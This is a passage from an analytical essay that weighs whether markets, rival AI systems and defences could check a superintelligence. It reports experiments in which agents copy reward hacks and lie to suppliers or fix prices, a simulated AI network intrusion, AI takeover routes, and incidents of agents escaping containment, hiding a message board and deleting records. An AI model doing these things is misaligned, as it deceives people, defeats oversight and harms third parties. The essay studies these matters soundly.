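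He gave 80,000 Hours a much harder case, a plague that kills 45% of those infected and spreads from each case to 18 others. He thought clean air might plausibly cut the 18 to nine or less, but at nine the plague would still spread extremely fast. Six of the 40% measures would be needed to bring 18 below one. Vaccines that prevent infection could make up the difference, but for an outbreak to shrink, the share of people who are immune must exceed 1 − 1/R, where R is the number of others each case infects. That is 94% when R is 18 and 89% when it is nine. For a disease this infectious, clean air would mostly give people more time to respond, which is why Buterin also wants early detection through wastewater and a vaccine within a month.

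The calculation is optimistic in other ways. If the same careful people take all three precautions and everyone else takes none, the disease keeps spreading among the rest. An attacker could also choose a pathogen that does not travel through the air. Wiblin worried in the same interview that people can repair a computer's weaknesses almost immediately but are stuck with the human body. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) similarly argues that even a very capable AI might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker AI helped to design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Filters avoid part of this problem because they change the room instead of the body, but they only work against pathogens that spread through the air.

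### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a more general reason to doubt that defence can always win. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, and asks whether one is black, meaning an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. His vulnerable world hypothesis, which *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom* quotes, is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the crimes that almost everyone condemns, no world authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation is a lower bar than extinction. As *Civilizational vulnerabilities* explains, it means the death of at least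 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom's first kind of vulnerability is "easy nukes", a world in which making something as destructive as a nuclear bomb is simple. If a million people could do it, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year, the world could expect about one attempt a year. A defence that stopped 99% of attempts would leave about a 39% chance that at least one succeeds within 50 years. To bring that chance below 1%, the defence would have to stop more than 99.98% of attempts.

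The usual objection is that an attacker needs to succeed only once. How serious this is depends on how much damage one success does. In the epidemic example, the attacker releases the pathogen, but a few hundred people fall ill instead of millions. Good computer security can likewise confine an intruder to one machine. Defence is therefore most likely to work against attacks that have to spread before they do much damage. It is less effective against a bomb, though a society with independent supplies of food and electricity could lose a city and recover.

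Whether an invention is a black ball also depends on the defences that exist when it appears. A virus that would devastate today's world might be a nuisance in the 2042 that Buterin imagines, and he hopes to have defences ready before some of the dangerous inventions arrive. But Bostrom's argument needs only one dangerous capability that defences can't stop, so no list of successful defences can refute it. A society that speeds up technology in general will also reach any black balls sooner.

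The computer scientist Wei Dai raised a similar worry about AI. He argued that AI will probably speed up research in every direction, and that one field in which attack wins may be enough to cause extinction. Buterin replied that strength in one field can make up for weakness in another. Cannons defeated castle walls, but he thinks it unclear whether physical warfare as a whole favours attack more than it did a thousand years ago. This argument works for wars over territory, where many technologies contribute to the same contest. It is less convincing for a plague, because excellent computer security does not protect people from infection. Buterin accepted that even if defence wins in the end, the transition could be rocky.

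Bostrom thinks stabilizing a vulnerable world would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. In one of his scenarios, everyone wears a "freedom tag" that streams video and audio for machines to check. Buterin objects that central authorities are often the source of the risk. He notes that research funded by several governments may have caused the COVID pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. But a comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes Bostrom as saying that the strength of the case for surveillance depends on how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true, and adds that he goes on to discuss the drawbacks.

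The two men would agree about any danger that filters and vaccines can handle, since nobody would need to watch the whole population. They disagree about inventions with no adequate defence. With those, Buterin would have to accept either the danger or some of the control he fears. He told 80,000 Hours that he was open to slowing specific sectors if it became clear that defence was not enough.

### Tools with two uses

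Many defensive tools also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of software that detects vulnerabilities, which malicious users can also run. Buterin admits that some technologies serve both defence and attack, and he is especially wary of weapons. Someone may start building them to help defend Ukraine, he says, and a year later find something completely different happening in Gaza.

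The best reply depends on the technology. An air filter or a store of food has almost no offensive use. A tool that finds software bugs is obviously useful to attackers, but developers can run it before they publish their code, which gives them a head start. They don't have that head start with software already in use, because attackers and defenders begin searching at the same time. It therefore matters a great deal who gets a powerful bug-finding tool first, and Buterin's preference for open access is hard to reconcile with giving defenders time to make repairs.

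Companies could also misuse the word "defensive". Buterin told 80,000 Hours that when he publishes an idea about Ethereum, people often change about 10% of what they do and redescribe the other 90% to match. An AI company could likewise call its next model a defensive technology. Buterin answered that any ideology can be misused this way and that good ideas need "teeth of some kind", with people in charge who care more about the goal than about profit, though he didn't say who those people would be.

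### Paying for protection

The people who pay for protection often receive only a small part of the benefit. Suppose air filters for a café cost $2,000 and spare customers and their families $10,000 worth of illness, but bring the owner only $500 in extra trade. The owner will not buy them, even though the total benefit exceeds the cost. Buterin's insistence on openness makes protection harder to fund, because a company that gives away its vaccine designs can't easily charge for them. In *d/acc* he concedes that the leading projects in most of the fields he discusses are proprietary.

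Some kinds of protection do sell. Cryptocurrency wallets compete partly by warning their users about scams, and the start-up investor Entrepreneur First launched a programme in 2024 for companies that build defensive technology. Governments could pay for the rest. Buterin said that many neglected measures against disease would need at most about $5 billion of public money. But he was still calling them neglected four years after COVID had shown the need, and both he and Wiblin found support for such work surprisingly weak. Governments that didn't pay for clean air after a pandemic may not do so because of a warning about a future one.

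An unusual charitable donation has filled part of the gap. In 2021 Buterin received a large quantity of Shiba Inu coins, a joke currency, and gave many of them to an Indian COVID relief group. He expected the group to get at most $25 million for them, but it raised about $470 million. Some of the money went to Balvi, which funds open-source work on air quality, vaccines and early detection. This has paid for useful research, but similar windfalls can't be relied on in future.

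Buterin also promotes quadratic funding, a way to share out money for public goods. In the standard version, a project receives

total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one person's contribution. If 100 people each give $1, the project gets $10,000. If one person gives $100, it gets $100. The formula therefore favours projects that many people value. It also invites cheating, since one person with 100 fake accounts can look like a crowd. Buterin designed a version that limits the matching money for each pair of contributors, so that someone with k accounts can take at most an amount proportional to k². He acknowledges a further problem, that well-known projects win while obscure but essential ones get nothing.

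Quadratic funding may be a wiser way to allocate money for protection than leaving the choice to a committee, but someone else must still supply the matching fund, which provides $9,900 of the $10,000 in the first example.

### A superintelligence as the attacker

In *d/acc*, Buterin asks how an AI would take over the world and matches each answer to one of his fields of defence. If it hacks computers, people need computer security. If it creates a plague, they need protection against disease. If it persuades people to trust it, or to distrust one another, they need better defences for shared information.

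Suppose each of the three routes would independently give a hostile AI a 50% chance of success. An AI that could try all three would succeed about 88% of the time. If better defences cut each chance to 10%, the total would fall to about 27%, which is much lower but still far from safe. This also assumes that there are no other routes. Buterin himself raised nanotechnology as a possible weapon and asked how anyone would begin to defend against it.

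Some defences do not depend on being cleverer than the attacker. If a mathematical proof correctly shows that a program never reveals a password, no amount of intelligence can make the proof false. An air filter removes a particle no matter who designed the particle. But the proof covers only the program, and an AI might exploit the chip that runs the program or persuade someone to give the password away. Shared information is even harder to protect, because tools such as Community Notes rely on the judgement of their voters. A false note that persuaded people of every political view would earn a very high helpfulness score.

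Garfinkel and Dafoe's model illustrates how complete a defence may need to be. If the world's important software has 10,000 flaws and defenders find 9,900, an AI that finds all of them can still use the other 100. The defenders could find the remaining flaws with an AI of similar ability, but they would have to trust it. The defence premise would then depend on the balance premise, which Buterin doubts.

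He concedes that d/acc can't handle superintelligence by itself. In *My techno-optimism* he wrote that somebody will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, unless a world government can stop every small group with a laptop, and that people using tools with their hands could not hold their own against it. He also accepts that there may be too little time to build defences. Critics from the AI safety community told him that his defences would be fine if strong AI were fifty years away, but that AGI might be only three years away and superintelligence another three after that. He called this the most compelling argument against his first essay. He has since suggested liability rules and a way to pause AI hardware, but regards both as temporary, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

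### Merging with AI

Buterin's answer is again that people should merge with AI, in stages. He would begin with tools that need constant human direction. He often went through about twenty rounds of corrections to get a specific picture from an AI image generator, and he would like more AI to work this way. Later tools would track eye movements or read electrical signals from muscles. Brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a machine, would come next, followed perhaps eventually by uploading, which means running a human mind on a computer.

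He argues that this would be safer because people would take part in every step of a decision and have less reason to leave the whole plan to an AI. He also thinks "you should just stop" is an unappealing message for developers, whereas d/acc offers them profitable work that is less likely to end badly. Uploading would be a form of physical defence too, since a person with a backup could survive an attack on the body.

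Wiblin's fear that people would slow a superintelligence down is a serious one. For an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, waiting one second for a reply is like a person waiting about 17 minutes. Buterin expects brain-computer interfaces to cut the communication delay from seconds to milliseconds, and a ten-millisecond delay would be like ten seconds. But a faster connection doesn't reduce the time the person needs to think about the answer.

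Merging would also give attackers new targets. A hacker might be able to read and write a person's thoughts through their interface, and a thief might steal a backup of a mind. Buterin recognizes the danger and wants open-source groups that specialize in security to lead the work. The plan thus relies on computer security already being very good, and a superintelligence would threaten that security.

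Merging also would not ensure that the merged people were kind. The first people to merge might gain a great advantage over everyone else, and an ambitious one could become the attacker. Buterin acknowledges this fear but thinks independent superintelligent AI would make the same problem worse. Wiblin also doubted the timing, because he thought in 2024 that very dangerous AI might exist within five or ten years and that brain-computer interfaces would take longer.

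Wiblin also questioned whether people need to stay in charge. He had enjoyed his childhood, when adults he didn't fully understand kept him safe, and he could imagine being happy in a similar position again. Buterin answered that many people who are rich enough to retire keep working because they want to do bigger things. People will reasonably disagree about this, but even someone who would be content to be looked after needs protection from an AI that doesn't intend to do so.

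## Experiments on competing agents and on attack and defence

Using one AI to watch another works only if the watcher stays honest when the other breaks the rules. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on whether AI agents copy one another's cheating. Vaid registered each experiment's design and predictions before running it. The experiments covered 20,111 agents built on six commercial models, but this total counts an agent again in every round, so there were fewer separate agents.

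### How cheating spreads

Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of visible tests. One test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test required. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

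When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a file of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before the file contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence about grading in the team's instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Thirty of 68 solitary agents cheated when their instructions included this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team members whose instructions omitted it.

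Once the file showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then varied the number of accepted cheats in the file for three OpenAI models:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

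Accepted cheats had a similar effect on every OpenAI model in the study and on two small open-weight models. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model, never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

A cheat in the file shows an agent a method that works and suggests that the method is allowed. To separate the two effects, Vaid showed agents identical code and changed only the label. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the file included a note that an audit had reversed the code's acceptance. Approval clearly matters, but most agents copied the code even after the system had withdrawn approval, perhaps because the code passed a test that no program could pass without cheating.

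The habit also carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. When given an empty file for that problem, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and another 64 always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and those without one cheated 2% of the time.

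Not all of this cheating spread from agent to agent. The planted cheater's six neighbours made up only about 3% of the 191 remaining agents, so most of the first 11% to cheat can't have been copying it. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did with an empty file, which suggests that seeing others fail also leads agents to cheat. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so a cheat does not always spread through a large group.

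### Whether agents that copy can also check

One of the experiments is more encouraging for the idea that AI systems could police one another. Vaid had gpt-5.6-luna, the model that cheated readily, review other agents' submissions. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so a model can evidently recognize a cheat that it would commit itself.

Rejecting the cheats did not stop the spread, though. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file, nearly always one marked as rejected, 59 cheated. The same reviewer would probably have caught all 59 if it had judged them just as strictly. Reviewers may keep bad work out even while the workers become less honest, which is tolerable as long as a reviewer checks all the work. The experiment does not show whether a reviewer would stay strict after seeing other reviewers let cheats through.

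Honest agents could also slow the spread if they warned the others early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the file contained no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% when the cheat was marked there as accepted. When one of six teammates cheated and the file contained no verdict, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Google DeepMind told a larger swarm of 100 agents to prove mathematical statements without cheating. tbreak reports that after 37 genuine solutions, one agent found a loophole in the automatic checker, and the swarm "solved" the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the fake proofs spread through a shared library that stored every accepted proof automatically. About 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers, who audited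 the fakes, warned their peers, filed complaints and proposed stricter checks. They outnumbered the 14% who cheated but failed to stop them because they had no way to enforce anything. Objections may be rare outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* mentions no evidence that any agents in one real swarm tried to report or stop the others.

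Vaid's results are more direct evidence about teamwork than about the balance premise, because the agents were teammates and none lost anything when another cheated. Rival systems with different owners would have more reason to expose one another. Every task was also a programming problem with one faulty test, and most of the experiments used a single model and a planted cheat.

But the study gives another reason to doubt that AI systems would go wrong independently, since they share training methods and may also learn from one another's behaviour. Using several different models could help, as the record of Claude Opus 5.5 suggests. However, Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so it isn't safe to assume that one company's models will always be the reliable ones.

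### Rival sellers in a simulated market

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models for safety, created *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, and its score is its bank balance at the end. In the Arena version, several models compete by running machines at the same location. They often get into price wars, and they often try to avoid them. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel to fix prices.

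Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test that summer in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 and then immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to Reece (2026), who was summarizing a TechCrunch report.

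Each seller has a strong incentive to do this. Suppose three sellers would share 300 sales equally at the agreed price. Each would make 100 × $0.65, or $65. A seller that undercuts the others by a cent and takes every customer makes 300 × $0.64, or $192. This supports the hope that AI systems will find it hard to conspire, because each can gain by betraying the rest. But rivals that can't trust one another don't necessarily benefit anyone else. Sol's betrayal saved its customers only one cent a bottle.

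For the selection premise, the important question is whether honest models earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average balances for models running a machine alone, along with their conduct there and in the Arena:

| Model | Average balance, alone | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
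| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected price-fixing about thirty times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. Some lies were elaborate. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts.

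Astra, the model that earned most, was honest, which gives the optimists some support. In an earlier Arena contest, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 with "clean tactics" while Opus lied to suppliers and denied refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). The outlet's source was a post by Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5. But GPT-6 Sol, which lied, came a close second to Astra and won three of its four Arena games.

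Comparing different models can't show whether lying increases profit, because a better business strategist may earn more whether or not it lies. Andon Labs would need to run the same model with and without lying. In one episode, though, a lie did get Opus 5.5 a lower price. It told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00 for a soda, when it was really paying $1.35. The new supplier could not check the claim and matched the false price.

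Conduct also improved in some new models and worsened in others. Opus 5.5 gave up the price-fixing of Opus 5, while GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. A few months earlier, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* had reported that Fable 5 returned to deceptive tactics that a previous Claude model had largely dropped. Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. The simulated customers didn't cause these changes, since they don't decide which models the developers train next. In terms of the Price equation, the simulations measure a trait and an income, but not how many copies of each model people will run.

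The simulated market also has almost no law. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* attributes the misconduct partly to the lack of effective enforcement and adds that the models behaved worse in the Arena than alone. The models also knew that they were in a simulation. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the test and recalled details from the paper about it. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model suspected a trap. It ordered only small quantities and finished twelfth. A model that knows it is playing a game may lie more freely, as people do in poker, or behave better because it expects an examiner, so its conduct is an uncertain guide to what it would do with a real shop.

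### An attack on an undefended company network

The most striking recent experiment in computer security tested AI models on attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The country's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike earlier test networks, this one had strong protections and no deliberate way in. Each model had to gain administrative control of the fictional company's research systems without human help.

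| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. If its true success rate were 80%, it would do that only 7% of the time, so the true rate is probably higher. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April. The newer models also did original research, forming hypotheses and building their own tools, and AISI had not seen this in tests on its earlier networks.

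Some features of the test made the attacks easier than usual. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what the public can do with them. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and that one of the usual Windows protections was off. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organizations rely on. But better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might have made the attacks more effective.

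Most importantly, no security team watched the network for intruders, and no person or AI responded to them, although automatic protection software was running. The test measures only attack, so it cannot show whether attack or defence has the advantage.

An active defender could change the result a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that a security team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing and removing an intruder. An attack lasting 42.6 hours would then go unnoticed about 1% of the time, one lasting 15.4 hours about 20%, and one lasting 5.3 hours about 57%. Faster models would therefore be much harder to stop, even if their success rate on an undefended network stayed the same. Nobody knows the real hourly chance for these models, which might also attack more quietly on a network that appeared to be monitored. AISI had already noted in July 2026 that its simulated networks lacked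 active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that involve real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, but neither model solved any in the most difficult group. These tests did not measure defence either.

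### Finding and repairing flaws

The best comparable test of AI as a defender is older. In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its two-year AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered automatic systems that searched open-source software for flaws and wrote repairs. According to *SoK*, a 2026 study of the competition, the systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 projects without human help, and each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models.

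The organizers planted 63 flaws for the final. Together, the systems found 54 (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Repairs took 45 minutes on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%. In the final, the systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They repaired 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs, CyberScoop reports.

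Repairing flaws was harder than finding them, which matters for Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which better tools on both sides eventually help the defender. Without repairs, an attacker that found 54 of the 63 planted flaws could use all 54. With 43 repaired, an attacker with the same tools as the defender would find the same 54 and could use 11, while one that found 54 at random could use about 17. That is a large gain for the defender, but far from the bug-free code Buterin hopes for. The 86% detection rate also applies only to planted flaws, and nobody knows how many real ones the systems missed in 54 million lines of code.

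The costs were low, averaging about $152 per task according to DARPA, though a task could be either reporting a flaw or repairing one. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending of $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that the teams repaired. One team working alone might have spent less per repair, because the seven teams duplicated one another's work. Neither figure is comparable with the $168 cost of breaking into Zero Energy, because a successful attack may need only a few flaws.

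These results are also 16 months older than AISI's, so they probably understate what AI can now do for defenders. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the UK government is exploring the use of newer models to protect its own departments. A fair contest would run an attacking AI and a defending AI on the same network at the same time, with the same model and budget.

### Which premises the experiments reach

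The evidence on the selection premise is mixed. GPT-6 Astra shows that an honest model can earn the most in a market, and Claude Opus 5.5 shows that a developer can make a model that refuses to copy a cheat. But Vaid's agents often broke a rule when an automatic check rewarded them for it, and Opus 5.5 got a better price by lying to a supplier that could not verify the claim. The last two results weaken the claim that competition will favour good behaviour that buyers can't observe.

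Vaid's strict reviewer and the sellers that betrayed their cartel give the balance premise some support. The spread of cheating counts against it, as does the failure of DeepMind's whistleblowers, who needed a way to act on what they knew. The central claim has hardly been tested. None of these experiments let one system try to seize control while rivals with different owners tried to stop it, and none made the leader much more capable than the rest.

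For the defence premise, the AI Cyber Challenge supports the hope that machines can find and repair software flaws cheaply, while Zero Energy gives reason to doubt that careful network design is enough without active defenders. Both concern computers, so they offer no evidence about whether clean air and fast vaccines could contain an engineered plague.

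## What deployed systems, companies and defences have shown

The three premises ultimately concern AI systems more powerful than those of 2026. Companies can still switch off the 2026 systems, so a year without a takeover is little evidence that markets, rivals or defences would stop a superintelligence. But these systems have already broken into other companies' networks and found flaws in the cryptography that protects the internet. How people responded gives some evidence of how the supposed safeguards work when less is at stake.

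### OpenAI's runaway agents

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of its AI models. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the models began working together to cheat. They set up a secret message board inside the company, used it through May and June, and found a way onto the internet. Staff failed to notice for weeks. When they spotted the escape, they cleaned up the affected system, but the models got out again two days later. OpenAI shut the models down only after they had hacked another AI company in July.

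That company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that an agent spent days inside its network trying to cheat on an internal OpenAI test, and that the hacking also compromised accounts at four other companies. According to a report on the agents covered by Shepparton News, they also hacked parts of OpenAI's own systems, cheated on tests involving a protein database and a spreadsheet, and sometimes deleted or altered records of what they had done.

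Fortune reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. One was the breach in June of a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September. Information Age reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

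Markets can punish misconduct only if someone notices it, and people outside OpenAI noticed some of the company's misconduct before it admitted it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that agents made over 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki from mid-May onwards. OpenAI had known for weeks and said nothing, later explaining that the incident was similar to ones it had already shared. Fortune (2026) reports that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, identified the activity and then found more affected sites. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* counts ten further sites, but describes the agents' posts there as more like spam than hacking.

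Nineteen is therefore a minimum. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, keeps a wider record of such events in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. The selection premise depends on the detection rate, which nobody can calculate for OpenAI without knowing how many cases its staff missed.

### Whether anyone paid for it

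Customers did not desert OpenAI in the months when the hack became public. The Next Web reported that the company took in $10 billion between July and September, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Growth may have stalled later. According to Fortune's account of a Wall Street Journal report, annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Some customers may have left because they no longer trusted the company, but stronger competitors could equally explain a two-month pause. CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies* notes that Anthropic had disclosed similar breaches, so customers would also have found it hard to choose a safer supplier.

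Investors may have had more influence. In early September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to persuade Wall Street that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous. OpenAI said then that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and that it would at first give only trusted testers access to the strongest of those abilities. Holding back part of a product is a commercial sacrifice, and this is the best evidence from the episode that a company will make one for the sake of caution. According to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI has also extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for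 models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

Market pressure alone probably doesn't explain these changes, because governments were pressing OpenAI at the same time. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Courts have had little time to act, since a lawsuit over a July hack would rarely reach a judgment by December.

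Most of the victims were also bystanders, who could complain to a journalist, a regulator or a judge but could not punish OpenAI by taking their business elsewhere. The episode therefore fits Boudry and Friederich's version of selection, in which much of the selection comes from rules and liability, better than Verdon's, in which the market alone produces caution.

### Who has the models and the chips

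Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models. The balance premise is more plausible with three leaders than with one, and there is some evidence that they are close in ability. Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered weaknesses in cryptography within the same few months, which would be surprising if either were far ahead in mathematics.

Hedlin reports a July estimate from AISI that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability. A single estimate can't show whether the gap is growing, but models can improve a lot in that time. Between April and the start of December, they went from breaking into AISI's weakly defended test network to breaking into Zero Energy. A developer seven months behind would be missing most of that progress.

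Computing power is much less evenly spread than skill. It limits how large a model developers can train and how many copies they can run, so it would matter a lot in any contest between AI systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15%. With those shares, American developers could run five copies of a model for every one that Chinese developers ran.

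The research group Epoch AI measures a data centre's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents. The site is one of China's largest, but it had only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch's comparison that month. This implies that Colossus 2 had about 1.2 million.

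This gap will probably widen. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow by about three-quarters, reaching 141,000 in early 2028. It also reports that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the record would rise more than fourfold over the same period, and Horinger would have about 3% of the largest site's capacity, down from 7%.

Horinger now has about as much computing power as the world's largest site had in August 2024, according to Epoch's list of past record-holders, so it is more than two years behind. But the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind. So developers can apparently make up partly for a lack of chips, perhaps by copying published methods, using several smaller sites or renting capacity abroad.

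The supply of chips is a separate question, and here the ratio is slowly improving for China. AI chips need a fast kind of memory called HBM, which Chinese factories have struggled to make. Epoch AI compares Huawei's position with Nvidia's in the following way, and the last row multiplies the other two:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 73 times | 11 times |
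| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | nearly 3 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power of chips produced | about 200 times | about 100 times |

Huawei would go from roughly 0.5% of Nvidia's output to 1%. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its own supply of memory in 2028, it would reach only 11%.

A political decision about chip exports could change the balance of computing power between the US and China much faster than engineering could. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028. The estimates are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't tell how China uses its computing power without better records of who the customers are.

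There is more of a contest among American companies. Sites owned or used by SpaceX, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic have all held the record since 2024. Epoch lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which SpaceX's AI division owns, so a developer can evidently rent a huge machine from a competitor. But the competitor could refuse to renew the lease, and a balance of power that relied on such leases could change quickly.

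This evidence for the balance premise is mixed. Several companies are close together, but nearly all of them answer to the same government, and most countries have very little computing power of their own. No one has yet built an AI that could seize power if its rivals let it. The absence of a takeover so far could mean that rivals kept AI systems in check, or only that no system was strong enough to try.

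### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

When someone connects to a bank, public-key cryptography lets the two computers agree on a secret key and lets the bank prove its identity. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard to solve. Experts have long expected large quantum computers to solve the problems behind RSA and elliptic curves, the most widely used systems, so governments and companies had already started replacing them with "post-quantum" standards. Many of these rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

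AI began to find cryptographic weaknesses before quantum computers did. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a common cipher, and an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. Neither attack affected any system in use.

More serious news came on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It did so because AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some systems in use. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies told the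 government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

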